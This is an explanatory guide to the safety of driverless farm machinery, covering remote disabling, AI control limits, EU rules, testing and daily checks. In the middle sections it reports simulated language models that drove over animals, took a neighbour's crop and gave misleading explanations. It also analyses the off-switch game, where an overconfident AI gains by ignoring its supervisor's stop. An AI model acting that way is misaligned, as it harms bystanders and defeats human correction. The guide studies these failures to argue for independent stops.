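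The command should also do as little as possible. It should prevent the machine from starting again but should not cut the power while the machine is moving. If a fault is too dangerous to wait for the end of the job, the machine should make a controlled stop in a suitable place and then be blocked from restarting.

Owners need a way to restart a wrongly disabled machine without waiting for the maker. A recovery code in the farm's safe would let them do this, even in a field without a signal. A thief who found the code could use it too, so owners should not keep it with the machine. No recovery code can prevent soldiers from forcing the owner to hand it over.

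Before buying a machine, a farm should get written answers on who can disable it, for what reasons and with how much notice, and on how the owner can appeal. An unpaid bill should not be a reason to disable it during harvest. The farm should also ask whether the machine needs regular permission from the maker's server to keep working, because such a machine could become unusable if the maker withdraws support.

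## Keeping control when an AI model makes decisions

Cards and codes control which people may start a driverless machine or change its route, but they don't limit an onboard AI model that makes such decisions by itself. The designer has to limit the model in other ways, and the right limit depends on what the model does.

### Three uses of AI and a limit for each

A field machine can use AI to recognise obstacles, plan its work and decide whether to carry on after a stop. The model can be wrong in any of these uses, and something other than the model has to catch the error.

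| Use | Example of a wrong output | Possible result | Independent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising obstacles | "Clear" when a picker is crouching ahead | The machine hits the picker | A detector of another type; lower speed; keeping people out |
| Planning work | A route along a steep bank | The machine rolls over | A check of the plan before the start; zone, speed and tilt limits during the work |
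| Deciding whether to resume | "Continue" when the picker is still there | The machine hits the person it stopped for | A start lock that the model can't open |

A supervisor can't react fast enough to correct a recognition error before it takes effect, so a second detector that fails under different conditions has to catch it. Two copies of one network trained on the same pictures will probably both miss the same crouching picker, but a bumper detects contact without relying on those pictures.

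A bad plan leaves more time to intervene, because an ordinary program can check the route against the field map and the limits on slope and speed before the machine moves, and reject any route that fails. The zone monitor and a tilt sensor then enforce the limits during the work, whatever the plan contains. These checks become more important as researchers try out *language models*, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots, on farm machinery. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) concerns language models that write the numerical weights of a neural network, which then steers a real tractor. Nobody can tell what such a network will do by reading its weights, so the limits on steering and speed have to be enforced outside it.

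The decision to resume is the easiest to limit, because the machine has already stopped and waiting longer usually delays the work by only minutes. A model can help by labelling the obstacle as a likely thistle, or by picking the camera view that shows it best. The earlier rules on restarting still apply, whatever the model's output.

### EU rules for self-evolving control systems

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets three extra requirements for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and work with varying levels of autonomy:

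- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.
- The machine must be able to record data on how its safety software makes decisions, and must keep the data for one year after collecting it.

The limit on task and space means the maker has to define the task precisely enough for a program to check. A usable definition lists the fields, the tools that may run, the maximum speed and the range of header heights. An instruction such as "harvest the wheat" is too vague. The movement space is the operating zone, and the monitor that enforces it should not take its map from the AI model.

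The Regulation does not specify who makes a correction or how. At a minimum, correction means a stop button. A cautious maker would also keep the last tested version of the model on the machine, so that a trained person can restore it if an update causes problems. Correction must be possible "at all times", including during harvest week in a field without a signal, so restoring the old version should not depend on the maker's server.

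Another rule in the same section covers all control systems, whether or not they are self-evolving. It prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. Suppose a detector learned from its supervisor's restarts. After nine restarts for thistles, it might classify a child as a thistle too. The machine can safely collect the pictures, but the maker should retrain the detector, test the new version and release it as an update.

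The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which machines the three extra requirements cover. Intertek (2025), a company that sells AI testing, interprets the term broadly enough to include a network that learned from examples before sale and has not changed since, as most AI in use does. Intertek argues that the unpredictability comes from the way the system learned, whether or not it is still learning. But in ordinary language, a network that has stopped changing is not evolving, and Intertek benefits commercially from the broad reading.

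The answer determines whether a third party has to assess the detector. According to a summary by the European Parliament, this assessment is mandatory for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. On the narrow reading, a maker could assess a frozen person detector without a third party. Even on the broad reading, when such a system is built into a machine, only the embedded system has to be assessed, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance from the organisations that carry out these assessments. The assessment therefore need not establish whether the harvester can stop within the distance at which its detector works.

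There is still no official guidance on these requirements. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission's published chapter on control systems covers only outside influences and the five-year log of interventions, and in October 2026 the editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. In the meantime, makers should apply the three requirements to any trained detector, because this costs little, and ask an assessment body in writing whether the detector needs an outside assessment.

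### What the decision record should contain

The five-year log can show that somebody installed version 4.2 of the detector in June, while the one-year decision record should show why that version did not stop the harvester on 3 August.

A record of stops alone can't show this, because a missed person causes no stop. The machine should also record what the detector reported while the harvester carried on, including weak detections below the threshold for stopping. A useful entry contains:

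- the time, position, speed and software version
- the output of each detector and how certain it was
- what the planning model requested and what the safety controller allowed
- any command from a person

If each log entry takes 200 bytes and the machine writes ten a second, the log grows by 7.2 MB an hour, or about 7 GB in a year of 1,000 working hours. Continuous video at 2 Mbit/s would take 900 GB over the same year. The machine can instead keep only the video from ten seconds before to ten seconds after each stop or weak detection, which takes 5 MB each time.

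A one-year retention period is short for a machine that does the same job once a year, because the records of one harvest begin to expire as the next one starts, before anyone can compare the two. The Regulation restricts what these records can be used for, as it does for the log, so the owner's contract should grant access to them too and require that they be kept longer.

Section 1.1.6 requires self-evolving machinery, where relevant, to give operators an understandable explanation of what it will do and why. A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any action, and that reason may be wrong, so the record should contain more than the model's own explanation.

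### Language models driving simulated tractors

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when an animal blocks a tractor's path. Nine models each ran a pair of simulated tractors for 30 shifts on a small grid farm with 18 animals. At the barn, the model picked the next crop to collect. The tractor drove there by itself and stopped if something was in the way. The model could then drive on without using extra fuel, swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture, which used more. The same model therefore planned the work and decided whether to resume.

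Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel and damaged the tractor. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, which shows that the models could follow the rules of the game.

The researchers counted 7,201 decisions. The share of animal encounters in which the model drove on ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra (3 of 712) to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini (162 of 164). A spared animal could block the route again, so these percentages are not the share of animals killed. GPT-4o mini killed 5.4 of the 18 animals in an average shift. Sparing the animals did not have to reduce the harvest much, since Terra also brought in more of its own crop than any other model. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, although the briefing did not distinguish between them.

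In these runs, the briefing told each model that its team would be scored on crops delivered, teamwork and morality. It didn't define morality or mention animals. The researchers then removed morality from the briefing and ran the same shifts again:

| Model | Drove on, with morality in the briefing | Drove on, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
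| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove on in 17.8% of encounters when the briefing included morality. It has no comparable second figure because its step-by-step reasoning was effectively off in that run. Switching off reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5% to 94.3% under the same moral briefing. A maker might switch it off just to get faster answers.

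A more explicit instruction worked better. When the briefing stated that the treatment of animals would be scored, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.0% to 0.6% and Haiku 4.5's from 7.5% to 0.4%. The researchers tested this on only these two models and did not test an outright ban on driving over animals.

The effect of the moral briefing was also fragile. The briefing contained four points about the controls, left over from an earlier version of the game. None mentioned animals, though one repeated that the tractor could flatten things without penalty. Removing all four cut Sonnet 5's rate from 17.8% to about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.7% to about 4%. In further tests on Gemini, filler text of the same length did not restore the higher rate, and no single point explained the change. On a real machine, an engineer who added four lines about fuel could change how it responds to animals without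 realising it. Every change to a model's instructions therefore needs a new test, as a change to the brake software would.

The explanations were also unreliable. Terra's three kills were all boars, and it sent the message "Continuing; boar is safe to pass per briefing" with one of them. The briefing had said only that driving over things would not harm the tractor. DeepSeek V3.1 sent no message with any of its 12 kills.

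Two other results support limits set outside the model. Every model took corn from the neighbour's field, and the moral briefing made no significant difference to how much they took. The game had listed the neighbour's crops among the available goals. On a real farm, an operating zone that ends at the fence would remove that option for any model, whatever its instructions.

A machine that gets no valid answer from its model must stay stopped. The game instead treated an unusable reply as a decision to drive on. Only 0.2% of replies were unusable, but at that rate a machine that asked its model 50 times a day would get one about every ten days. The researchers excluded two models that failed to answer in more than a fifth of encounters. One of them, Claude Opus 5, gave no answer in 26.5% of encounters because of a content filter.

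These percentages can't predict how many animals a real harvester would hit. The game identified every animal correctly, with no dust or missed detections, and there were no people in the field. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that models might behave differently in real life, and that the rates in the middle of the range depend on the wording of the briefing. The rates also vary by chance, with three identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash giving results from 38.7% to 45.1%. The simulation does show that a few lines of text can reverse a model's decision to resume, which is reason enough not to rely on such a model as a safety function.

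The models also had no option to stay where they were and ask a person, which is what a real machine should do when in doubt.

### When waiting for a person pays off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used game theory to work out when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot has planned an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human. It can announce the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it can only estimate what that is. The advantage of waiting is

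Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the value of the action to the human, *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows it, and E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. If Δ is positive, waiting is the best option.

Suppose a harvester has stopped at a shape in the crop. Driving on gains 10 in time saved if the shape is a weed, but loses 20 in repairs if it is a steel pipe. The harvester's AI estimates the chance of a weed at 0.6, so driving on yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Waiting for a supervisor who is always right yields 0.6 × 10 = +6 on average, because the supervisor lets the harvester drive on only if the shape is a weed.

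Now suppose the AI estimates a 0.95 chance of a weed and the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time. Driving on has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4. By its own estimate, the harvester does better by ignoring the supervisor. With the other values unchanged, this holds whenever the supervisor is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time.

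This is reasonable if the 0.95 estimate is right, but the fault may be in the estimate itself. Suppose dust on the lens has misled the AI and the true chance of a weed is still 0.6. The harvester drives on expecting 8.5 but gets −2 on average, when waiting for the same fallible supervisor would have averaged +3.2. The same error makes the stop necessary and removes the harvester's reason to wait for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude that an overconfident agent is difficult to correct. They also found that an underconfident agent is ineffective, so making the AI less certain is only a partial solution. For example, a harvester that asked about every weed would overwhelm its supervisor.

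A stop control should therefore work even when the AI estimates that carrying on is better. The AI should also have no say in whose stop command counts. In the paper's example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a field machine is usually safe when it stands still, so even a child should be able to stop it.

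The game greatly simplifies conditions on a farm. It covers a single decision, whereas a supervisor makes many and gets tired. The human is also the robot's only source of information, while a harvester can slow down and scan the shape again. The paper acknowledges both limits. It also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but a supervisor looking at a grey picture can miss a person as easily as a pipe. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and describes the original assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers players who can't observe everything, which is closer to the situation of a supervisor with a tablet.

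The AI on today's field machines generally doesn't reason this way, which is the largest difference from the game. A person detector doesn't estimate its supervisor's reliability or plan to disable a switch, so the game is a poor guide to what a harvester will do. The case for an independent stop still holds, because a software crash or a wrong setting can block a stop without any such reasoning. A person's life also can't be priced like the pipe, so the decision should not depend on such a calculation when a person might be in the way.

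### Separating the stop path from the model

The wheels and tools should move only when the model requests it and a separate safety controller allows it, but either should be able to stop them. The stop buttons, the supervisor's stop command, the zone monitor and the detectors all connect to the safety controller, which acts directly on the brakes and tool drives. The model's computer can send requests to this controller, but it must have no way to:

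- cancel or delay a stop
- reset an emergency stop or open the start lock
- change the operating zone or the detector's settings
- delete records or hold back an alert

Each request should expire after about half a second, so that the machine stops if the model's computer crashes.

A neural network that detects people needs a connection to the stop path so it can trigger stops, but it should never be able to cancel a stop that came from a button or another sensor. If the network reports "clear" while the bumper is touching something, the machine must stay stopped.

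A planning model can also weaken the protection indirectly, for example by choosing a high speed beside a hedge that hides people until they are 3 m away. The safety controller should limit the speed according to how far the sensors can see. With the braking figures used earlier, a machine that detects a person 3 m away can stop in time from about 9 km/h if the person stands still, but only from a little under 5 km/h if they are walking towards it.

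The supervisor needs information that has not passed through the model, because a tired supervisor might believe a message from the model that the shape ahead is safe to pass. The alert should show the detector's output and the picture directly from the safety controller, with any language model text labelled and shown separately.

A safety controller that is separate from the AI model will sometimes stop the machine for a thistle that the model has correctly identified. Letting the model overrule the controller would avoid those stops, but it would also let the machine keep driving when the model mistakes a child for a thistle.

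## Checking that stops and supervision work, before sale and before each job

A safety controller that can overrule the AI model protects people only if it works, and nobody can tell whether it does by looking at the machine. The maker has to show that it works before sale. The farm then has to check it again before each job, because a harvester that stopped correctly at the factory may later have mud on its scanner or worn brakes.

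### The maker's evidence

A buyer should ask for five documents. The hazard list comes first because the others depend on it.

| Document | What it should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Every way the machine could hurt someone, including through misuse | The list is the same as for the model with a driver |
| Required performance levels | A level for each safety function, with the reasons | One level for the whole machine |
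| Fault injection report | Each fault the engineers introduced and what the machine did | No failures at all |
| Field trial report | The number of encounters with people or dummies, the conditions and every late stop | Hours worked, with no count of encounters |
| Operating conditions | Crops, slopes, light, weather and speeds, with numbers | "Suitable for normal farm use" |

The performance level applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the brakes. A level e controller that works a level c brake valve does not give a level e stop. *ISO 13849-1* builds the level from several quantities, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists:

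- The *category* describes the layout of the system, such as whether a second channel can stop the machine if the first one fails.
- The *mean time to dangerous failure* is how long a channel works, on average, before it fails in a way that could prevent a stop.
- *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself.
- A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables both channels, such as the loss of a shared power supply.

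The maker calculates the probability of a dangerous failure per hour mostly on paper, from component data. Engineers test the calculation by *fault injection*, in which they deliberately break something and record what the machine does. On a harvester, they might unplug a laser scanner while the machine is moving, crash the planning computer, or keep feeding the safety controller the same camera image. The frozen image is the hardest of these faults to detect, both for the controller and for a supervisor watching a screen.

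Some faults should leave the machine able to work safely but prevent it from restarting. Suppose a stop button has two separate circuits and engineers disable one. The button should still stop the machine, which should then not restart until somebody repairs the circuit. If it does restart, a fault in the second circuit could leave the farm with a button that looks normal but does not work.

If the engineers inject 50 equally likely dangerous faults and the machine detects 45, its diagnostic coverage is 90%. Knowing which five it missed is more useful to the buyer than the percentage, because the farm may be able to check for those faults by hand each morning.

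Makers can take some of their tests from published methods. Japan's NARO published its main test methods and criteria for autonomous farm machinery in English in 2021, according to the references in *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025).

### What ISO 18497-4 covers

The fourth part of the international standard for autonomous farm machines covers verification and validation. *Verification* checks that a machine meets its specification, such as stopping within 4.4 m, and *validation* checks that the specification suits the work. A machine that always stops within 4.4 m passes verification but fails validation in a crop that hides a child until the machine is 3 m away.

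According to ISO's abstract, part 4 gives principles for writing more specific safety requirements, means of verification and instructions for users. It covers significant hazards in normal operation and service, during both intended use and misuse the maker can reasonably foresee. It does not apply to forestry, work on public roads, or machines made before it was published in July 2024.

A buyer therefore learns little from a maker's claim to have followed part 4 unless the test plan comes with it. The buyer needs to know which tests the maker ran, on which version of the machine, and what result would have counted as a failure.

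### A model of a light-treatment robot

Designers must make some choices before field trials are possible. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare designs at that stage by calculating how often each would expose someone to harm. One member of the team works for Saga Robotics, which makes the Thorvald vineyard robots. The robot in the study treats strawberries with UV-C lamps at night. Because it does this weekly, it has many chances to meet workers, visitors, children and animals.

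An earlier hazard study found that the riskiest moment is when the robot moves from one row to the next and a worker approaches from the side. If the robot detects the worker only when they are less than 3.6 m away, it switches off its UV-C lamps too late. The model focuses on this situation and divides the surroundings into three zones. The red zone, where UV-C may injure someone, extends 3 m from the robot. The yellow zone extends from 3 m to 7 m, and the green zone lies beyond that.

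Three parts of the model advance together, one step at a time:

- A person moves closer or further away, with a probability that depends on how well they understand the danger.
- The robot works along a row or changes rows, in a ratio of about ten to one. It pauses if its detector reports someone in the green or yellow zone.
- The detector notices the person with a fixed probability for each zone.

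A program called PRISM then works through every possible sequence of steps and calculates the probability that someone is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows. The model cautiously counts this as an immediate injury, although the harm from UV-C depends on how long a person is exposed as well as how close they are. It assumes there is no fence, and it accounts for the robot's lights and sirens only through the probabilities that people approach.

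Those probabilities are assumptions:

| Person | Enters the green zone | Goes on to yellow | Goes on to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to reach the robot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unaware of the risk but cautious | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Aware of the risk | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying along each row gives chances of 100%, about 25% and 7.5% that somebody walks in without turning back. The researchers also assumed three detectors. The best noticed people 99% of the time in both zones, the normal one noticed them 70% of the time in the yellow zone and 40% in the green, and the third did not work.

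Without a working detector, the probability of injury exceeded 0.1. The normal detector reduced the risk by a factor of about 10, and the best one by about 100. Greater awareness also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level by itself. On these figures, a better detector is a better choice for a maker than a louder siren.

Adam and colleagues are too generous in equating the two reductions with *safety integrity levels* 1 and 2, which are reliability grades in the general standard IEC 61508. The standard uses reduction factors for protection that has to act no more than once a year. When protection has to act more often, as it would on a busy fruit farm, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 2 allows fewer than one per million hours. That failure rate can't be calculated from the model.

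The factor of 100 also depends heavily on the assumption that the best detector misses only one person in 100. Bell's camera and lidar networks missed between 6% and 17% of people in orchard images and scans. The model is useful for comparing designs and finding which numbers matter most, but the maker still has to measure those numbers on a real robot.

### Writing down the conditions for a wheat harvest

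A trial result applies only to the conditions of the trial, so the maker has to describe them precisely. Felske and colleagues, two of whom work for the harvester maker CLAAS, divide the description into four parts: the process, the scenery, the environment and moving objects. They added the process because farm machines change their surroundings as they work. In their example, a combine cuts wheat 40 to 60 cm tall down to stubble of 5 to 25 cm. A detector that finds a person in stubble during a trial may miss the same person in standing wheat.

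The engineers then make up scenarios and compare them with the description. When a scenario conflicts with the description, they change one or the other, and they continue until no new scenario requires a change.

The wheat example starts with a combine that works day and night. Trained people first harvest the headland, the strip around the edge of the field, so that the boundary is easy to detect. Other machines may collect the grain or sow the next crop at the same time, and the supervisor is responsible for coordinating them. People may be in the field only inside a machine. The combine stops working autonomously only in heavy rain or dense fog. Six scenarios exposed gaps in this description, including these:

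| Scenario | What the description lacked |
|---|---|
| Light rain in New Zealand, with a car parked beside the field | A limit to one region, and an entry for other vehicles |
| A walker and a dog crossing a field in Portugal under a low sun | An entry for people on foot |
| A tractor raising a dense cloud of dust | A limit on dust |
| Spectators with umbrellas at the edge of the field | An entry for people carrying things, who may look different to a detector |
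| A foggy morning with damp grain | A limit on grain moisture |

The revised description covers winter wheat in Portugal. It rules out work when visibility is 25 m or less in fog or rain, or 50 m or less in dust. It also requires a minimum distance from other machines and limits slope, humidity and grain moisture, but uses placeholder letters for these values. Felske and colleagues call their examples highly simplified, and a machine for sale needs a number in place of each letter. Wheat flattened by rain would fall outside the height range of 40 to 60 cm, so a combine with this description should leave it to a driver.

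The most important change was adding people to the description. The first version kept everyone inside a machine, but the researchers concluded that nobody can effectively prevent people from entering a field under normal conditions. The maker therefore has to test whether the machine detects people. A maker who only writes "no people in the field" leaves the farmer to deal with the problem.

Their other example, a tractor cultivating stubble, shows how such a description can go wrong. The description excludes people 2 m tall or more, because a hypothetical detector might classify them as trees. The tractor therefore can't detect that a tall walker is outside its limits, and the farm can't measure everyone on the footpath. A condition protects people only if the machine can detect when it no longer holds or the farm can enforce it. Otherwise the maker has to improve the detector.

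Felske and colleagues recommend that the trials include realistic variation in people's skin tone, body size, clothing and behaviour. They also recommend testing beyond the stated limits. For example, if the description rules out dust with 50 m of visibility, the engineers should drive the combine into thicker dust and see whether it stops.

### How many clean trials are enough

The 3/*n* rule used earlier for Monarch's record comes from a short calculation. Suppose a harvester fails to stop for a person with probability *p* each time. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

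(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The maker needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the harvester fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. A hundred trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

Failures raise the number of trials needed:

| Failures during the trials | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
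| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

The maker should fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get good results by luck. If the harvester fails on trial 2,500 and the engineers change the detector, the count starts again, since the earlier trials tested a different version.

At two minutes each, 3,000 trials with a dummy take 100 hours, which is feasible for a maker. But one failure in 1,000 is still not very good. If 100 harvesters each encounter 50 people in their path in a season, at that rate they would fail to stop five times a year on average. The maker can run more trials, and the farm can reduce encounters by keeping people out of the field.

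The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the encounters on the farm. Suppose a detector fails once in 10,000 encounters in clear air but once in 20 in dust. If the maker runs all 3,000 trials in clear air, there is a 74% chance of a perfect result. If one encounter in ten on the farm happens in dust, the real failure rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

or one in 200, five times the rate that the trials seemed to support. Had the maker run 300 of the 3,000 trials in dust, about 15 of them would have failed and exposed the problem.

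Averages can hide a bad condition too, so each important condition needs its own count. If 3,000 clean trials are divided equally among standing wheat, stubble, dust, low sun and darkness, each condition has 600, which is only enough to support a failure rate below one in 200. Repeating one test 600 times doesn't help much, because detecting a dummy that always stands upright in the same place shows only that the detector can find that dummy there. The trials should vary the dummy's position, posture, clothing and direction of movement, and should hide part of it in the crop.

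Trials can't establish the performance level of the hardware. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so by the same arithmetic a trial would have to run for three million hours without one. A fleet of 100 machines working 1,000 hours a year would need 30 years, and ten times as long for level e. Makers therefore rely on component data and fault injection for the hardware, and use trials for what those methods can't show, such as whether the camera recognises a picker.

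### The British and Australian codes

After the sale, the farm takes over much of the checking. The British code of practice, BS 8646:2023, applies to machines on the ground, including in greenhouses and polytunnels. BSI, the standards body that publishes it, says in *New guidance launches to support safe & secure use of crop robots* (2023) that the code gives guidance on risk management, farm planning, maintenance and training. BSI lists the Health and Safety Executive, the National Farmers' Union, John Deere and the Ramblers, who represent walkers, among the committee's members.

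The code costs £198 and is voluntary, but according to Future Farming, investigators and insurers will ask after an accident whether the farm followed it. In the same article, James Lowenberg-DeBoer, an economist who helped draft the code, says companies have struggled under rigid "one-size-fits-all" rules elsewhere. A flexible code lets a farm choose precautions that suit its fields. But two farms can both claim to follow it while doing very different things, so an assessor needs to see the records.

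BSI's proposed *Revision to BS 8646* lists definitions of "bystander" and "co-worker", fuller guidance on moving machines between fields, and tables of environmental factors and operating zone features. The proposal treats a public highway as an operating zone only when a person operates the machine manually.

The Australian code is free, and more of its detail is public. Three industry bodies wrote it with input from AGCO, CNH, John Deere, Kubota and Nufarm Croplands, drawing on a 2015 code for driverless mining machines. The manufacturers contributed technical knowledge, but they also gained a say in how much work falls to their customers. Grain Producers Australia sets a demanding overall standard. Over time, the controls should make the work at least as safe as work with conventional machines, even if communications fail.

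### From site assessment to the first job

The Australian code recommends a thorough risk assessment of the site before the farm decides to buy. Distributors should take part, since they know what the machine can't do. The British code also covers site planning. A course outline from Lantra, a training organisation, mentions public rights of way, existing infrastructure, the limits of the machine, mapping and route planning.

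A useful assessment compares the maker's operating conditions with each field. For a wheat field, the assessor would record the steepest slope, the footpaths, the places where trees block satellite signals, and where people will park, eat and refuel. Some fields will not meet the conditions, and finding this out is cheaper before the farm signs the contract. The farm can still use the machine elsewhere.

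The next stage is *commissioning*, the tests and handover on the farm. Grain Producers Australia's code recommends a separate area for this, written procedures, and tests of the safety systems, the work itself and the connections between systems. The farm and the supplier also need a formal way to deal with unresolved defects. For example, a farm that accepts a harvester with a camera fault should not use autonomous mode until the fault is fixed. The code suggests starting small and building up, so the first job might be one machine working in one open field in daylight.

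Training has to end with evidence that people can do the job. Under the Australian code, somebody verifies each person's competence before they start and documents the assessment, and people retrain when the equipment or the procedure changes. Watching a presentation proves very little. These would be better tests:

- The supervisor receives an alert with a blurred picture, refuses to restart and sends someone to look.
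- A grain cart driver explains where to wait and what to do before getting out.
- A seasonal worker who has never used the machine finds a red button and presses it.
- A mechanic replaces a sensor and carries out the maker's test before returning the machine to service.

The code lists staff turnover as a separate risk. If a farm's only trained supervisor leaves, the farm has no one to run the machine, even if its records are good.

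A farm needs more than signs to keep people out of the operating zone. The code calls for controls on access by people, animals and vehicles, and for planned places where drivers can load, unload and refill. For example, the farm can put the grain trailer outside the zone so that its driver has no reason to walk in. The farm also needs a rule for changing between manual and autonomous mode, because someone who was safe beside a harvester with a driver may not know that the driver has left. The simplest rule is that everyone leaves the zone and one named person counts them out before anybody selects autonomous mode.

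The emergency plan should explain how to shut down the machine and close off all or part of the zone. Grain Producers Australia recommends both tabletop discussions and drills with everybody on site, and specifically mentions fire. A drill will reveal problems that are easy to miss in a written plan, such as a gate too narrow for a fire engine or a phone with no signal at the far end of the field.

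### A one-page check for a harvest day

The Australian code recommends regular tests of the safety stop but doesn't set an interval. A daily test is sensible at harvest, because vibration, straw and mud can disable a sensor or a button overnight or within a shift. Monarch's trial conditions in California included a daily sensor test for the same reason. A daily test can find parts that have broken since the last one, but it can't prove that the machine is reliable, because thirty daily tests without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%.

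The check below combines the topics covered by the two codes with the stop rules and figures given earlier. A trained person carries it out on open ground, with everyone else outside the zone. The cutter bar and reel are switched off for the moving tests, which use a dummy, never a volunteer.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Crop, slope, light, dust and weather are within the maker's limits | Any one is outside them or not on the list |
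| People | Everyone is accounted for, and the gates and paths are clear | There is an empty car at the gate and nobody knows whose it is |
| Map | The boundary matches the ground | There is a new ditch, bale or trailer inside it |
| Software | The version is the one the farm last tested | It has changed since then |
| Sensors | They are clean, undamaged and uncovered | There is mud, tape, a crack or a fault message |
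| Red buttons | Each one stops travel and tools, and nothing moves on release | A button does nothing, or something restarts |
| Supervisor's stop | The right machine stops promptly | Another machine stops, or nothing happens |
| Lost link | With the tablet off, the machine slows and stops within the set time | It carries on |
| Detection | The machine stops short of a dummy in stubble and at the edge of the crop | It touches the dummy or stops late, even once |
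| Stopping distance | It is within the maker's figure for an empty tank | It is longer |
| Supervisor | A named, trained person is signed in and has a deputy | "Someone will keep an eye on it" |
| Emergency plan | The phone works in the field, and the extinguishers are full | Nobody can give the fire service a location |

A single failure keeps the machine out of autonomous mode until someone fixes the problem and repeats the check. The person doing the check signs the page and needs the authority to refuse a start, even when rain is on the way. A 20-minute check would take about 3% of a ten-hour day.

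The stopping distance is worth measuring with a tape, because people are bad at noticing gradual wear. With the braking figures used earlier, a harvester stops from 12 km/h in 4.4 m, or in 5.4 m if its brakes have lost a quarter of their force, and few people would notice the extra metre by eye. The pass mark has to be the stopping distance with an empty tank. A heavy load of grain lengthens that distance, so a pass mark that allowed for the load would let worn brakes pass.

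After the morning checks, the supervisor should check the conditions again when the light, wind or dust changes, and check the map and the people again in each new field. After a collision, a repair or a software update, the farm should repeat the detection and stopping tests. The Australian code also requires the maker's calibration and validation tests after a repair or upgrade, and it allows operators in the field to make only the sensor changes that the maker supports.

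### Reporting what went wrong

Under the Australian code, reports of work injuries go to the safety regulator, as they would with an ordinary tractor. Reports of equipment incidents go to the dealer, who passes them to the maker, and reports of pesticide incidents go to the company that holds the product's registration or permit. The code also calls for farms to set up a way for workers to report hazards and serious near misses.

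A near miss with a driverless machine can be easy to overlook because there was no driver in the cab to be alarmed by it. The farm should count as near misses any stop closer to a person than the maker's stated margin, any crossing of the zone boundary, and any restart while somebody was still in the danger zone. Whoever writes the report should save the machine's records and the video before restarting the machine, in case new data overwrites them. The report should include the time and place, the mode, the software version, the speed, the crop, the light, the distance to the person, and what the supervisor could see.

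Recording the mode takes one word, and California's advisory committee found so few figures largely because accident reports omit it. Recording it also helps the maker find faults. If 40 farms each report one late stop in low sun, the maker can recognise a fault that each farm might have dismissed as bad luck, and can tell all its customers to stop work an hour before sunset until it is fixed.

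## Isolating, recovering and decommissioning a machine

When a driverless harvester fails its morning check or stops halfway across a field, somebody has to walk up to it and often reach inside. Its detectors cannot protect a person whose arms are already in the header, so that person needs the machine to be unable to move, whatever the software, the supervisor or a passer-by does.

### Cutting every energy source on a harvester

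In addition to the locks and the safe release of stored energy described earlier, section 1.6.3 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires clearly identified isolators for all energy sources. On a battery-powered harvester, the energy is in several places:

| Energy | Cut and lock | Release or hold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive battery | Padlock the main isolator open | Wait for the drive electronics to discharge | A meter shows a safe voltage at the maker's test point |
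| Low-voltage battery | Padlock its switch off | Nothing further | The screen and lights are dead |
| Hydraulic pressure | Isolate the pump's motor | Open the release valves, including those on the accumulators, which store oil under pressure | The gauges read zero |
| Raised header | Lock its valve | Lower it to the ground or fit the prop | It rests on the ground or the prop |
| Drum and reel | Isolate their drive | Wait for them to stop, then fit locking pins | Neither turns when someone pushes it with a bar |
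| Straw jammed under tension | Nothing to cut | Turn the shaft backwards with the maker's tool | The belt is slack |

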